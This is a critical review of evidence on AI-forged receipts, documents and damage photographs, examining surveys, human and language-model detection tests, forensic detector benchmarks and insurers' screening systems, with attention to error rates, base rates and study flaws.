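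The 36% therefore can't be read as the share of Americans who would commit insurance fraud with AI. Insurance Thought Leadership describes the Generation Z result as willingness to make "a small, rule-bending edit", which is much milder than Verisk's headline suggests. The question was also about what people would consider doing, not what they had done. In a separate Admiral survey, 13% of respondents admitted inflating an insurance claim by any method, and 25% had been tempted to.

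The gap between age groups is probably real, because a difference of 43 percentage points between the youngest and oldest is far too large to be due to chance. The 55% figure for Generation Z is less certain. If a fifth of the consumers belonged to that group, the margin of error would be about 7 points, even with a random sample.

Verisk also reports that 99% of "insurers" had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation. These were 300 individual claims professionals, and the figure says nothing about how often they encountered it. Suppose that one claim in 500 contains an altered document and that a handler who recognises every one of them deals with 500 claims a year. After five years, the chance of having met at least one is

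1 − (499/500)^2,500 ≈ 0.993

So almost everyone in the profession could answer yes even if 99.8% of claims contained nothing of the kind. The wording also covers documents manipulated without AI, which claims departments have been receiving for decades.

The claims professionals were less sure about detection. While 58% were very confident they could detect edits to real photographs or videos, only 32% were very confident they could identify a deepfake, meaning AI-generated or heavily manipulated media. Verisk has an interest in this result because it sells image-fraud detection to the companies these people work for. The answers also reflect the respondents' own view of their ability, which they may greatly overestimate or underestimate.

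## Tests of whether people and language models can spot a fake

Milliman, a consultancy that advises insurers, showed people photographs of damaged cars and asked them which were fake. *Accidents that never happened* (Gaweda, van Es and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants were right 50% of the time and that even experienced professionals did no better than chance. If the claims professionals in Verisk's survey are like Milliman's participants, many of the 58% who were very confident of spotting edited photographs are overconfident.

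People have done better at spotting fake receipts, at least those made by an early image model, and the best language models have done better than people. The reason is less clear than the researchers suggest.

### Photographs of damaged cars

Niels van der Laan, a partner at Milliman, described the test in an interview with the Dutch Association of Insurers. Participants each judged twenty images showing, for example, flat tyres, hail damage, or broken bumpers and mirrors. He put the average score at 46%, while the study's summary gives 50%. The interview took place after the report came out, so his figure may include people who took the test later. He also said that neither age nor experience with AI and fraud detection made a significant difference.

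Neither the summary nor the interview gives the number of participants, so it is hard to tell whether 46% is really worse than guessing. Someone guessing on twenty images will typically score within about 11 percentage points of 50%, and the average of n guessers will typically fall within about 11/√n points. That is 3.5 points for 10 participants, so 46% could easily be bad luck, but only about half a point for 400, which would make luck an unlikely explanation.

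Even a large sample would be inconclusive if everybody saw the same twenty pictures, because two photographs that only 5% of people judge correctly can lower an average of 50% to 45.5%. The share of fakes also matters. If 11 of the twenty were fake, a person who trusted every picture would score 45%. Claims handlers mostly see genuine photographs, so trust is a sensible habit for them, but it lowers their score in a test with many fakes. Under all of these interpretations, people still perform close to chance.

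The quality of the fakes also affects the score. Van der Laan said making a fake image of car damage was "very easy", but neither he nor the summary describes the method. The summary calls the pictures "AI-manipulated", which suggests that Milliman edited real photographs.

In larger experiments with AI images of all kinds, people did somewhat better than chance. In Microsoft's *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits and struggled with landscapes. People would plausibly score lower on car damage, since a photograph of a bumper contains no face and is mostly real if only the dent is fake.

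Milliman also tried off-the-shelf detection tools and got what Gaweda and colleagues call mixed results. Metadata analysis sometimes helped, but fraudsters can easily get round it, and more advanced forensic tools often performed poorly. Many online tools also require an insurer to upload sensitive customer data. The summary gives no recall or false-positive rate for any tool, so an insurer can't use it to choose one.

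Van der Laan recommended using people and software together because they notice different things. For example, he said, if a picture shows a broken side mirror but a reflection in it shows the mirror intact, a person can spot that fairly easily, while software may not. But people averaged 46% on the test, so either it contained few mistakes of that kind or people didn't look for them.

He also described the reverse fraud, in which the owner of a badly damaged car uses AI to make it look new, buys comprehensive cover and later claims for the damage. He thought this might be the greater risk in the Dutch market. Milliman's study dealt mainly with fake damage, so it provides little evidence on whether anyone would notice damage that had been edited out.

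### People and five language models on 1,235 receipts

In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested people and language models on 935 AI-generated receipts and 300 genuine ones. GPT-4o wrote the text of each fake, including the prices and the total, and GPT-Image-1 then drew it as a photograph of a paper receipt. GPT-Image-1 is the developers' version of the image generator OpenAI released in March 2025. The fakes covered 159 merchant categories, mostly North American, and the genuine receipts came from two public collections.

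Thirty people from a crowdsourcing platform rated the pictures. Zhang and colleagues didn't systematically record their occupations, so it isn't known whether any of them check receipts for a living. The raters answered questions about each receipt's typography, layout and visible faults, then scored its realism from 1 (clearly artificial) to 5 (indistinguishable from real). They spent a median of 14 seconds on each image. In an experiment with 50,444 participants, Kamali, Groh and colleagues (2025) found that how long an image is displayed affects how accurately people judge it. A busy manager may spend less than 14 seconds on a receipt for a $32 lunch.

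Zhang and colleagues inferred the thirty people's verdicts from their scores, without asking them whether a receipt was fake. Any receipt with a score of 3 or lower counted as one they had called fake. By this measure, people had a recall of 77.0% and a false-positive rate of 12.0%.

According to the paper, each person rated about 100 images, which would make about 3,000 ratings. But it also reports that 124 images received two ratings and nine received three. If the other 1,102 received one each, the total is only 1,377, or about 46 per person. Most of the human results therefore depend on one person's brief look at each receipt. When several people rated the same image, they agreed on which side of the cut-off it fell 77.4% of the time.

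Five language models that accept images judged the same receipts in February 2026. Each model had to score the receipt's appearance, check the sums, tax and rounding, and assess whether the address, goods and dates were plausible. It also had to classify the receipt as AI-generated or not.

| Who or what judged | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 0.975 |
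| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 0.890 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.873 |
| Calling every image fake | 100% | 100% | 0.862 |
| People (score of 3 or lower) | 77.0% | 12.0% | 0.852 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 0.685 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.204 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged items that really are fake:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

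The people flagged about 720 of the 935 fakes and 36 of the 300 genuine receipts. Their precision was therefore about 95% (720 of 756), which gives an F1 of 0.852. A rule that calls every image fake has perfect recall and a precision of 935/1,235, or 0.757. Its F1 is

2 × 0.757 × 1 / (0.757 + 1) ≈ 0.862

A rule that ignores what is on the receipts therefore gets a higher F1 score than thirty people who examined them and wrongly flagged only one genuine receipt in eight. This happens because three quarters of the set is fake and F1 doesn't count genuine receipts correctly cleared. Grok 4's score of 0.873 is no more impressive, since it flagged about 271 of the 300 genuine receipts. Llama 4 Scout flagged hardly any genuine receipts but missed 89% of the fakes.

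The mix of real and fake receipts also determines which model ranks first. In the earlier example of 1,000 receipts, 20 of them fake, the rates in the table imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would catch 19 fakes and wrongly flag 69 genuine receipts, for an F1 of about 0.36. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch 16 and wrongly flag 23, for an F1 of about 0.55. An employer would probably be better off with Gemini, unless catching three more fakes is worth checking 46 more genuine receipts. However, Gemini's false-positive rate is based on only about seven mistakes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 4.4%.

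### Did wrong sums give the fakes away?

In a test by Zhang and colleagues, people scored genuine receipts 1.87 points higher than fakes on average, a wider gap than any model's (Claude's was 1.38), yet they had a lower F1 score than Claude or Gemini. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because the fakes' main flaw was bad arithmetic, which a language model can check but people can't see at a glance. Claude reported an arithmetic error in 97.2% of the fakes, and Gemini in 85.9%.

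The explanation is plausible, since an image model draws a total without adding anything up. But the study wasn't designed to test it, and several of the study's numbers are inconsistent with it.

People were told to judge appearance only, so they couldn't check the arithmetic as an expense approver could with a suspicious bill. Their F1 also depends on the cut-off. If a score of 4 also counts as a fake verdict, their recall rises to 93.1%, their false-positive rate to 30.7% and their F1 to 0.917, which is better than Gemini's. Claude scores higher than people at every cut-off.

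People also may not have been the better judges of appearance, because a gap measured in points partly reflects how freely someone uses the ends of the scale. According to the paper's appendix, Claude gave 97.2% of the fakes an appearance score of 3 or lower, while people caught 77.0% at the same cut-off. The F1 for receipts that Claude scored 3 or lower was 0.989. If all of those receipts count as flagged, that F1 implies that only about 20 were genuine, a false-positive rate of about 7%. Claude's appearance score alone would then have done as well as its final verdict.

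However, Claude's appearance scores may reflect more than appearance. It gave all its answers about a receipt in one response, so a wrong sum may have lowered the appearance score, or an odd-looking receipt may have made it more likely to report a wrong sum. The figure is 97.2% for low appearance scores, reported sum errors and final verdicts, which suggests that the three weren't independent. The published results can't show which answer influenced the others.

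The biggest gap in the evidence is that Zhang and colleagues report how often the models found wrong sums on the fakes, but not on the genuine receipts. A discount or an illegible line can make a genuine receipt look as if it doesn't add up. Grok 4 reported wrong sums on 96.0% of the fakes but also called 90.3% of the genuine receipts fake, so its reports of wrong sums may mean very little. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that the models' assessments "have been confirmed to align with genuine arithmetic errors", but in another that independently verified arithmetic annotations "are absent".

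The models sometimes accepted a receipt even after reporting a wrong sum. Gemini reported wrong sums on 85.9% of the fakes but classified only 80.7% of all the fakes as fake, so it accepted at least 5% of them despite reporting a wrong sum. GPT-5 Nano did the same for at least 10%.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated how the models would perform without arithmetic errors to detect. They discarded a verdict of fake unless the model had also found a factual fault or scored the appearance at 2 or below. Claude's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.918 and Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840, while GPT-5 Nano's fell much further, from 0.685 to 0.518. Claude still scored well above the human raters' 0.852, which suggests that arithmetic doesn't explain most of its lead over them. The simulation is imperfect because the models had already seen the wrong sums when they judged everything else. A better test would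 use new fakes with correct sums.

Zhang and colleagues blame the image model for the wrong totals, but GPT-4o, which wrote the text for each fake, may well have made some of the errors, which the image model then copied. The team saved that text, so anyone with the files could use a short program to add up the prices and count how many totals were already wrong. This would partly settle where the errors came from, but the paper doesn't report such a count.

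Other clues came from how the researchers made this set. They specified a tax rate of 8.25% for the fakes, although the merchants included chains from Australia and the UK, where the standard rates are 10% and 20%. Some receipts had placeholder addresses such as "Anytown, USA", which someone claiming for a meal at a real restaurant would be less likely to leave in.

All the fakes were PNG files and all the genuine receipts were JPEGs, so a program could tell them apart perfectly by file type alone. There is no evidence that the language models did this, but JPEG compression leaves traces in the picture itself, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention converting the images to a common format. The uniform photographs in an earlier receipt collection also made its forgeries easy to separate.

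The paper contains careless errors. The model it calls Claude Sonnet 4 has the identifier "claude-sonnet-4-6", which suggests the later Claude Sonnet 4.6. A figure that should show sample receipts contains an instruction to replace it with actual images. The corresponding author gives an address at Scam.ai, a company that develops document-fraud detection products and benefits if people seem unable to spot fakes. However, the best detector in the study was a general-purpose model from another company, a result that does little to promote Scam.ai's products.

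By December 2026, a more serious problem is that the fakes in the test are out of date. A month after the paper appeared, OpenAI released Images 2.0, which has a mode that can work out a total before drawing it, and OpenAI has since replaced that model too. Zhang and colleagues expected wrong sums to become a less useful clue as image models improved. The language model's recall of 97.2% on receipts from GPT-Image-1 doesn't show how many of today's fakes it would catch.

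### Three loan reviewers

*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) tested three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. Each received a set of bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar documents from an invented loan applicant. The reviewers knew their work was for research, but not that anyone had altered the files.

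All 134 files were forgeries. The researchers made them from 47 genuine PDFs belonging to one person, using AI coding agents to replace his name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious applicants. The agents changed the text inside the PDFs but left the layout, amounts and dates alone, so reviewers could not spot the forgeries by checking the sums. These fakes are therefore more like a genuine receipt with one field changed than a receipt generated by an image model.

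The reviewers returned 132 judgements: 115 marked the file as clear, 15 marked it as suspicious, and two asked for more information. Ren and colleagues compared each stated reason with the original document and gave credit only if it pointed to something the forgery had changed. Fourteen judgements (10.6%) passed. All 14 cited mismatched identifiers: nine, different account numbers within one document; three, taxpayer numbers that differed between forms; and two, a letter about an account that no longer matched the applicant's other paperwork.

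No reviewer identified a forgery from its appearance. Some thought that transactions on savings statements looked cropped or that the backgrounds were inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shading and layout. These reviewers received credit only because they had also noticed the account numbers. Reviewers suspected three other files because of a large transfer, zero balances and oddly small tax amounts, all of which were genuine.

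Mismatches within one document were much easier to find. Reviewers reported a real sign of forgery in 9 of 23 judgements on such files, compared with 5 of 78 where the mismatch was only between documents. They found nothing in the 31 files without a known mismatch. The type of document may explain part of this, because most of those 31 were credit-card statements.

The editing software introduced the mismatches by mistake, and the researchers knowingly left them in. A more careful forgery would have removed the clues behind all 14 successes, although reviewers might then have found something else. Insurers have described similar successes. In the flooded-kitchen claim, for example, Allianz UK's staff found fake invoices before they analysed the water in the photograph. An expense approver who sees one receipt has much less to compare it with.

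Three reviewers are too few to estimate how well the profession performs, and each saw a different applicant's documents. They earned $25 or $30 for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, or at most about four minutes per file, and nobody recorded how long they spent. The researchers work for Scam.ai or collaborated with people who do. The packages contained no genuine documents, so the study can't show how often the same reviewers would have accused an honest applicant (the false-positive rate).

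One reviewer also reported mislabelled results and submitted a correction that changed 18 judgements from suspicious to clear. Ren and colleagues used the corrected version and don't say how many of the 18 had originally cited a real mismatch. With only 14 successes in the final count, even a few such judgements would have changed the result noticeably.

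## Tests of forensic software on generated receipts and damage photographs

Forensic software can measure image patterns too faint for people to see. Image models make fakes harder to detect, because a receipt may now be entirely generated, or have a single altered number that blends in with the paper around it. Several research teams tested detectors on both kinds of fake in 2026, but hardly anyone has published tests on damage photographs.

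### Traces of a generated image and of an inpainted field

When an image model generates a whole receipt, every pixel comes from the same process, so there is no boundary between real and fake areas for a detector to find. Many models first build a coarse version of the picture as a small grid of numbers, then enlarge it. In the simplest method, each number becomes a two-by-two block of identical pixels. Real models use smoother methods, but these can still leave regular relationships between neighbouring pixels that a camera sensor doesn't produce, and a detector can learn to recognise them.

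Checks of camera noise and compression could still find the boundary around a number inpainted on a genuine receipt, but the altered area is tiny. Suppose that a detector scores each patch of a picture and averages the scores, and that generated patches average 1.0 and genuine ones 0.1. A wholly generated receipt would score 1.0, but a genuine receipt with 0.9% of its area inpainted would score 0.108, which is almost impossible to tell from the 0.1 of an unaltered receipt. To catch the change, the software has to map the scores across the picture and find the odd patch.

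Some editing tools, including GPT-4o's generator, can make edits harder to detect because they redraw the entire picture to make one change. Every pixel in the resulting receipt is new, even where the text is still accurate, so software that searches for a mismatched patch may find nothing.

### One altered number

In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used image models to alter one field on each of 4,061 real receipts and forms. The field covered a median of 0.9% of the picture, and everything outside it stayed the same. They put the cost at about $0.01 an edit and the time at under a second. They checked every forgery by eye and discarded five of the seven image tools they tried, mostly because the text came out wrong or illegible, so all the fakes in the collection are fairly good.

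They measured detectors mainly by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine image, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(score of fake > score of genuine) + ½ P(scores equal)

If three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three genuine receipts score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one fake and one genuine receipt, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0.

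The test set had 812 forged images and 812 genuine ones. TruFor, a general detector that looks partly for breaks in camera noise, scored an AUC of 0.751. DocTamper, trained on documents with conventional edits, scored 0.563. GPT-4o, used as a judge without special training, scored 0.509.

Wu and colleagues conclude that AI-forged values are "indistinguishable to automated detectors". That is fair for GPT-4o, whose 95% confidence interval includes 0.5 (chance), and nearly fair for DocTamper. It is wrong for TruFor, which performed better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.726 to 0.776), though not well enough for an expense team to rely on.

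Estimating how many fakes a detector would catch at a tolerable false-positive rate requires an assumption about its scores as well as its AUC. If the scores of fakes and genuine images follow bell curves of equal width, TruFor's AUC of 0.751 means it would catch about 25% of fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine images. Among 1,000 receipts with 20 fakes, it would catch about five and wrongly flag 49. Under the same assumption and at the same false-positive rate, the AUC of 0.96 that TruFor's developers reported on an older test would mean catching about 80% of fakes.

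The older test used ordinary photographs with conventional edits, so the fall from 0.96 to 0.751 reflects changes in both subject and forgery method. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

Many receipts in their collection also have alterations that are unlikely to help an employee claim more money. Its largest source supplied 1,696 receipts, of which 931 had an altered telephone field and 457 had a change to part of the shop's address. Together these make up 34% of the whole collection. Prices and totals predominate only among the 1,000 Indonesian receipts, so the collection is not mainly a test of inflated totals.

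This matters most for GPT-4o's result. A language model can notice that a total doesn't match the items, but a changed phone number doesn't contradict anything else on the page. Wu and colleagues argue that such checks also fail on altered totals, but they don't report a separate result for those. They could have, since the test set includes about 200 of the Indonesian receipts.

TruFor also performed very differently on edits by the two image tools that passed the selection. Its AUC was 0.778 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which made about 90% of the forgeries, and 0.521 for the other tool. Only 85 test images came from the other tool, so the true AUC for its edits could plausibly be between 0.45 and 0.60.

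### The second version, made with GPT-Image-2

Scam AI, the detection company connected with GPT4o-Receipt, also distributes this collection and has since released a second version with 3,066 forgeries made by GPT-Image-2. It has the same commercial interest in poor results here, but other researchers can obtain the data and check them.

According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, TruFor scored 0.599 on the new forgeries and DocTamper scored 0.585 (presumably AUCs, as before). On the bell-curve assumption, TruFor's recall at a 5% false-positive rate would fall from about 25% to about 10%. People did no better, identifying the fakes 50.1% of the time.

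Scam AI describes the two versions as paired across image models, which suggests they share source documents. If so, the newer model is the most likely reason for TruFor's decline. DocTamper's score rose slightly, but it could not have fallen much.

ChannelNews reports that GPT-Image-2 classified nearly 85% of its own fakes as genuine. GPT-Image-2 generates images, so a related language model probably did the classifying. The implied detection rate of about 15% means little without a false-positive rate.

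### Thresholds that don't suit documents

A detector can rank the pixels of a receipt fairly well by how likely they are to have been altered and still mark the wrong area. In *DocForge-Bench*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 14 detectors on eight collections of altered documents and signs without retraining the detectors. They say the collections all predate AI editing, but one set of invented identity cards includes text replaced by AI. The corresponding author works at Scam.ai.

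Each detector scored every pixel from 0 to 1 and marked those scoring at least 0.5 as forged. TruFor averaged a pixel-level AUC of 0.83 across the collections, but an F1 of only 0.34 for the area it marked. Zhao and colleagues considered a detector reliable if it reached an F1 of 0.3 on six of the eight collections, and none did.

Most of the problem lies in how small the altered areas are. In one of the collections, which matches "Find it again", the median forged receipt had alterations in 0.27% of its pixels. On a receipt of a million pixels, that is 2,700. If a detector marks a fifth of the picture and covers every altered pixel, its F1 is still only

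2 × 2,700 / (200,000 + 2,700) ≈ 0.027

Edits cover 10–30% of the picture in the photographs usually used to train these detectors, so marking a fifth of the picture does much less harm there. On those receipts, the best detector had an F1 of 0.260 and the DocTamper model had 0.002, though only 35 forged receipts were available for the test.

Zhao and colleagues show that a new threshold can sometimes help. When they used ten sample images to set it, one detector's F1 on a collection of text forgeries rose from 0.104 to 0.255, and with 200 samples it reached 0.319. The relative gain is large, but the result is still poor, and they mostly chose cases where they expected a gain. In two comparison cases, the new threshold either didn't help or made results worse. According to their abstract, ten samples closed 39–55% of the gap to the best possible threshold, but in the detailed results those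 percentages are for 200 samples.

TruFor's pixel AUC on the first version of AIForge-Doc was 0.916, higher than its average on these mostly conventional document forgeries. Documents themselves, rather than AI editing, therefore probably caused much of its earlier fall from 0.96. The low score on GPT-Image-2's forgeries suggests that better image models have since made forgeries even harder to detect.

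Zhao and colleagues calculated these scores only on forged images, so they report no false-positive rate for genuine receipts, which is the more basic limitation for an employer. They left the question of whether a detector can tell an altered receipt from an untouched one to a future version.

Finding an edit is much easier if the genuine page already carries a watermark. *VeriOrigin* (2026) describes a system that embeds a watermark beforehand and then looks for places where it has changed. On 100 forgeries from AIForge-Doc, it reached an F1 of 0.955 for the altered area, compared with 0.812 and 0.131 for two other watermarking methods. However, someone has to watermark the image before the forger gets it. A hotel could do this to the receipts it emails, but with a café's paper receipt there is no image to watermark until the customer photographs it.

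### Wholly generated receipts

*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that includes receipts generated by GPT-Image-2. Its 12,095 images, about half of them generated, show receipts, tables, charts, app screenshots and two kinds of poster. There are 1,095 generated receipts and 986 genuine ones. The team ran five published detectors without retraining them, and asked Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available language model that accepts images, whether each picture was real or AI-generated.

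| Detector | Images tested | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | All categories | 81.2% | 3.2% |
| FreqNet | All categories | 16.7% | 0.8% |
| SPAI | All categories | 14.1% | 4.0% |
| CNNSpot | All categories | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| UnivFD | All categories | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | All categories | 59.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Receipts only | 84.7% | 3.7% |

Four of the five detectors classified most images, both fake and genuine, as genuine. UnivFD barely distinguished between the two, flagging 8% of the fakes and 6% of the genuine images. NPR (Neighboring Pixel Relationships) performed far better than the others. It looks for the regular pixel relationships that enlargement can leave behind.

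NPR's recall on receipts must be higher than its overall 81.2%. It missed 1,147 fakes in total, including nearly all of the 1,000 generated tables. Even if all of the other 150 or so misses, spread across five categories, were receipts, NPR would still have detected at least roughly 85% of the fake receipts. Wang and colleagues chart its recall by category but don't print the numbers.

Qwen's result on receipts is encouraging for employers, because anyone can run a general language model. Its rates are close to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash in GPT4o-Receipt, although the fakes in Qwen's test came from a newer image model. But the genuine receipts were Malaysian scans from a 2019 collection. The researchers based the fakes on the style of those scans, but Qwen may still have detected differences unrelated to AI.

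When the team saved the images as JPEGs at a quality setting of 65, NPR's recall fell to nearly zero in all six categories. NPR measures small differences between neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression rounds these off. Phones, messaging services and expense apps may all compress a picture during an ordinary claim, so a forger needs no special skill to benefit. The 81.2% could be irrelevant to an employer whose system compresses receipts on upload.

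File format may also have inflated NPR's original score, a weakness TextRich shares with GPT4o-Receipt. All the generated images were PNGs, while some of the genuine ones were JPEGs, so part of NPR's result could have come from detecting JPEG compression. File format can't be the whole explanation, since the generated tables were also PNGs and NPR missed nearly all of them. Strong blurring barely changed NPR's accuracy, which is odd for a method that depends on fine detail.

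### Why most flags would be wrong

Even NPR's score on uncompressed images would leave an expense team with mostly false alarms. Take 10,000 receipts, 50 of them AI-generated. With a recall of 81.2%, NPR catches about 41. With a false-positive rate of 3.2%, it also flags about 314 of the 9,950 genuine receipts. The share of flags that are right is

41 / (41 + 314) ≈ 0.115

or roughly one in nine. Qwen's rates on receipts give about one in ten.

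In TextRich, 96% of NPR's flags were right, because half of the images were fake. If fewer than one receipt in 1,000 were fake, as Expensify's count suggested in 2025, NPR would catch about eight fakes in 10,000 receipts and wrongly flag 315, so only one flag in 40 would be right.

The money at stake is also small. At the mean of about $101 in AppZen's count, the 41 fakes would be worth about $4,100, so an employer would save less than $12 for each of the 355 receipts it had to investigate. That is too little to justify calling a restaurant about each receipt, but it may be enough if the employer can automatically compare receipts with card payments.

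If 50 of 10,000 receipts were fake, NPR would need a false-positive rate of about 0.4%, one eighth of its actual rate, for half of its flags to be correct. A test with 986 genuine receipts is barely large enough to establish a rate that low, because a detector with that rate would wrongly flag only about four of them. Vendors that claim very low false-positive rates should therefore have test results on thousands of genuine receipts, preferably from the kind of customer they are selling to.

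### Documents compared with ordinary photographs

In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-generated documents are harder to detect than other generated pictures. They took 545 photographs of documents and 545 ordinary photographs, had the same image models redraw both sets, and saved all the generated images as high-quality JPEGs. They set the threshold for each of six detectors so that the detector accepted 95% of the genuine pictures.

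The average AUC was about 7 points lower (out of 100) for documents than for photographs. DDA, the detector with the highest recall, caught 72.7% of the fake photographs but 59.4% of the fake documents. The image models and settings were the same, so the difference must come from the subject of the picture.

Fu and colleagues attribute some of the detectors' failures to catch fakes to blank areas of the page. Many detectors examine only a square from the middle of a picture, and on a document that square may contain little text. The detector DDA caught 44.6% of the fakes when given areas without text and 63.1% when given areas dense with text. The image models seem to leave more usable evidence around the sharp edges of letters, which is consistent with the compression results on "Find it again".

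Dense text also lowered the detectors' scores overall, so at the usual threshold of 0.5 several detectors caught fewer fakes in dense text, even though they separated real from fake better there. The problem is similar to the one in DocForge-Bench, and it means that an employer can't safely rely on a detector's default threshold.

The team then built a larger collection, AIGDoc, with 27,000 AI-generated or AI-edited documents. Each of its 17 parts had equal numbers of genuine and fake images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best of nine existing detectors, PROBE, averaged 70.2% accuracy. On documents generated entirely by GPT-Image-2, PROBE scored 51.2%, while another detector, Effort, scored 74.2%.

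A detector that the team trained on ordinary photographs averaged 69.5%. The average rose to 79.1% when the detector examined the area with the most text instead of the centre, and training on documents raised it to 85.3%. But the detector still reached only 60.6% on edits by one recent image model. *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* (2026) argues that existing training collections cover too few languages, image types and image models to produce a robust detector.

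The worst results came from documents that had never been on paper, such as electronic files with an edited field. On one set of these, DDA was right 23.9% of the time, far below chance. Accuracy on a balanced set is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine files accepted, so those shares add up to 47.8%. DDA must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 52% of the genuine files, and more if it caught any fakes.

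Hotels, airlines and taxi apps email their receipts, so a tool that behaves like DDA could wrongly flag half of the honest travellers who submit one. This should worry employers more than the missed fakes. The document-trained detector did better on that set, at 65.6%, but fell to 50.0% on another. Fu and colleagues leave screenshots and photographs of reproduced documents to future work, although both are common in expense claims.

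Competitions have begun to test software that examines a document's pixels and meaning together. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (Koltsov and Vatolin, 2026) describes a system in which a tampering detector marks suspicious areas, one language model discards those that look genuine, and another searches for contradictions that leave no trace in the pixels. The system came third in the contest. Its ranking doesn't measure how many genuine receipts it would flag, but the design makes sense for expense claims, where a total may be wrong even when it looks authentic.

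### Photographs of damage

Insurers have far less evidence to rely on. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public benchmark of generated or inpainted damage to cars or buildings comparable to these document collections. Milliman's trial of off-the-shelf tools comes closest, but its summary gives no error rates.

The document tests give some reason to expect better results on damage photographs. A dented door fills much more of a photograph than an altered digit does of a receipt, so the software has a larger altered area to detect, although a thin crack in a windscreen may cover less than 1% of the picture. Car photographs also contain less blank space. But DDA's 72.7% can't be applied to real photographs with one added dent, because image models had entirely redrawn the ordinary photographs in the test by Fu and colleagues.

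Detectors could also produce more false positives on damage photographs, because crumpled metal, shattered glass and soot are rare in the everyday photographs they usually learn from. It isn't known whether the software mistakes these features for signs of AI. An insurer could check by running a detector on its own claims photographs from before 2022, which are very unlikely to contain AI edits. If the detector flagged none of 3,000 unrelated photographs, the insurer could be about 95% confident that the false-positive rate on such pictures was below 0.1% (3 ÷ 3,000). Measuring recall would take more work, because the insurer would need realistic fakes that had passed through the same phones and upload system as its customers' pictures.

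## How expense and claims teams changed their checks

Detectors miss many altered totals, and at realistic rates of fraud most of the receipts they flag are genuine, so a detector's score isn't a safe basis for deciding a claim. Some employers and insurers have responded by examining the image more closely, using software that also reads the document and passes doubtful cases to a person. Others rely less on the image and look for a record the claimant didn't make, such as a card payment, a flight booking or an engineer's report.

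Relying less on the image is the better response where an independent record exists, because a more advanced image model can't change a bank's records. But a cash purchase or a burst pipe in an empty house may leave no such record.

### One claim in SAS's screening system

SAS is an American company that sells data analysis and fraud detection software. In a press release of 28 May, SAS (2026) described a screening system it had built for an insurer facing a surge in fraudulent receipt images. In an invented example of how the system's stages fit together, a policyholder reports a stolen camera and uploads a receipt that lists the camera at £200 and VAT at £40. The policyholder has used an image model to change the total from £240 to £640.

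First, the system converts the picture into searchable text, including the shop's name, the date and the amounts. A language model then checks whether the content makes sense. SAS calls this "semantic reasoning" and doesn't list the checks, but obvious ones are whether the items add up to the total and whether the purchase came before the theft. Forensic software also examines the image for signs of manipulation and can highlight suspect areas, such as the total, for a human reviewer.

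The system combines these results into a risk score, which the insurer can use to approve the claim automatically, send it to a person or reject it. SAS describes the score as calibrated. In a calibrated system, about 30 of every 100 claims with a 30% score are fraudulent. The insurer can then weigh that chance against the cost of a review. If a review costs £20 and reviewers recognise four fifths of the fakes, a review pays for itself when

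chance of fraud × 0.8 × amount claimed > £20

Checking the £640 claim is worthwhile if the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, but for a £32 claim the chance has to exceed 78%. An insurer that follows this arithmetic will therefore knowingly pay many doubtful small claims.

To keep its fraud scores calibrated, an insurer has to investigate some low-scoring claims at random as well as the high-scoring ones. Otherwise it never learns how many of the low-scoring claims were fraudulent. A new image model can also make old scores misleading. SAS provides dashboards for monitoring risk trends and the outcomes of decisions, but they can show only outcomes that someone has established.

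Combining several signals is a good idea in principle. In the earlier example with 50 fakes among 10,000 receipts, a flag from NPR raised the chance that a receipt was fake from 0.5% to about 11%. Suppose that wrong totals are also ten times as common on fake receipts as on genuine ones, and that they occur independently of NPR's flags. NPR flags fakes about 25 times as often as genuine receipts, so the odds for a receipt with both signs are

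50/9,950 × 25 × 10 ≈ 1.26

or a chance of about 56%. The factor of ten is invented, and the result is too high if the two signals overlap. Even at 56%, automatic rejection would turn away 44 honest claimants for every 56 dishonest ones.

SAS gives no recall or false-positive rate for its system. It says software can detect anomalies that people can't, and illustrates the threat with pictures it made or altered, including a car with a fake crack in the windscreen and a chair with a fake coffee stain. The release doesn't report whether the system caught them. In a separate article, *The new face of insurance fraud*, SAS says insurers spend hundreds of thousands of pounds trying to detect doctored images. Without error rates, an insurer can't tell whether that money is well spent.

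### What expense platforms and auditors look for

AppZen, SAP Concur and Ramp sell the checks they describe, and none of the counts they gave the press came with both a recall and a false-positive rate. Ramp's method compares an invoice with the supplier's past bills and payment details. This gives it a clear advantage over examining the image, because it can flag an invoice that looks perfect.

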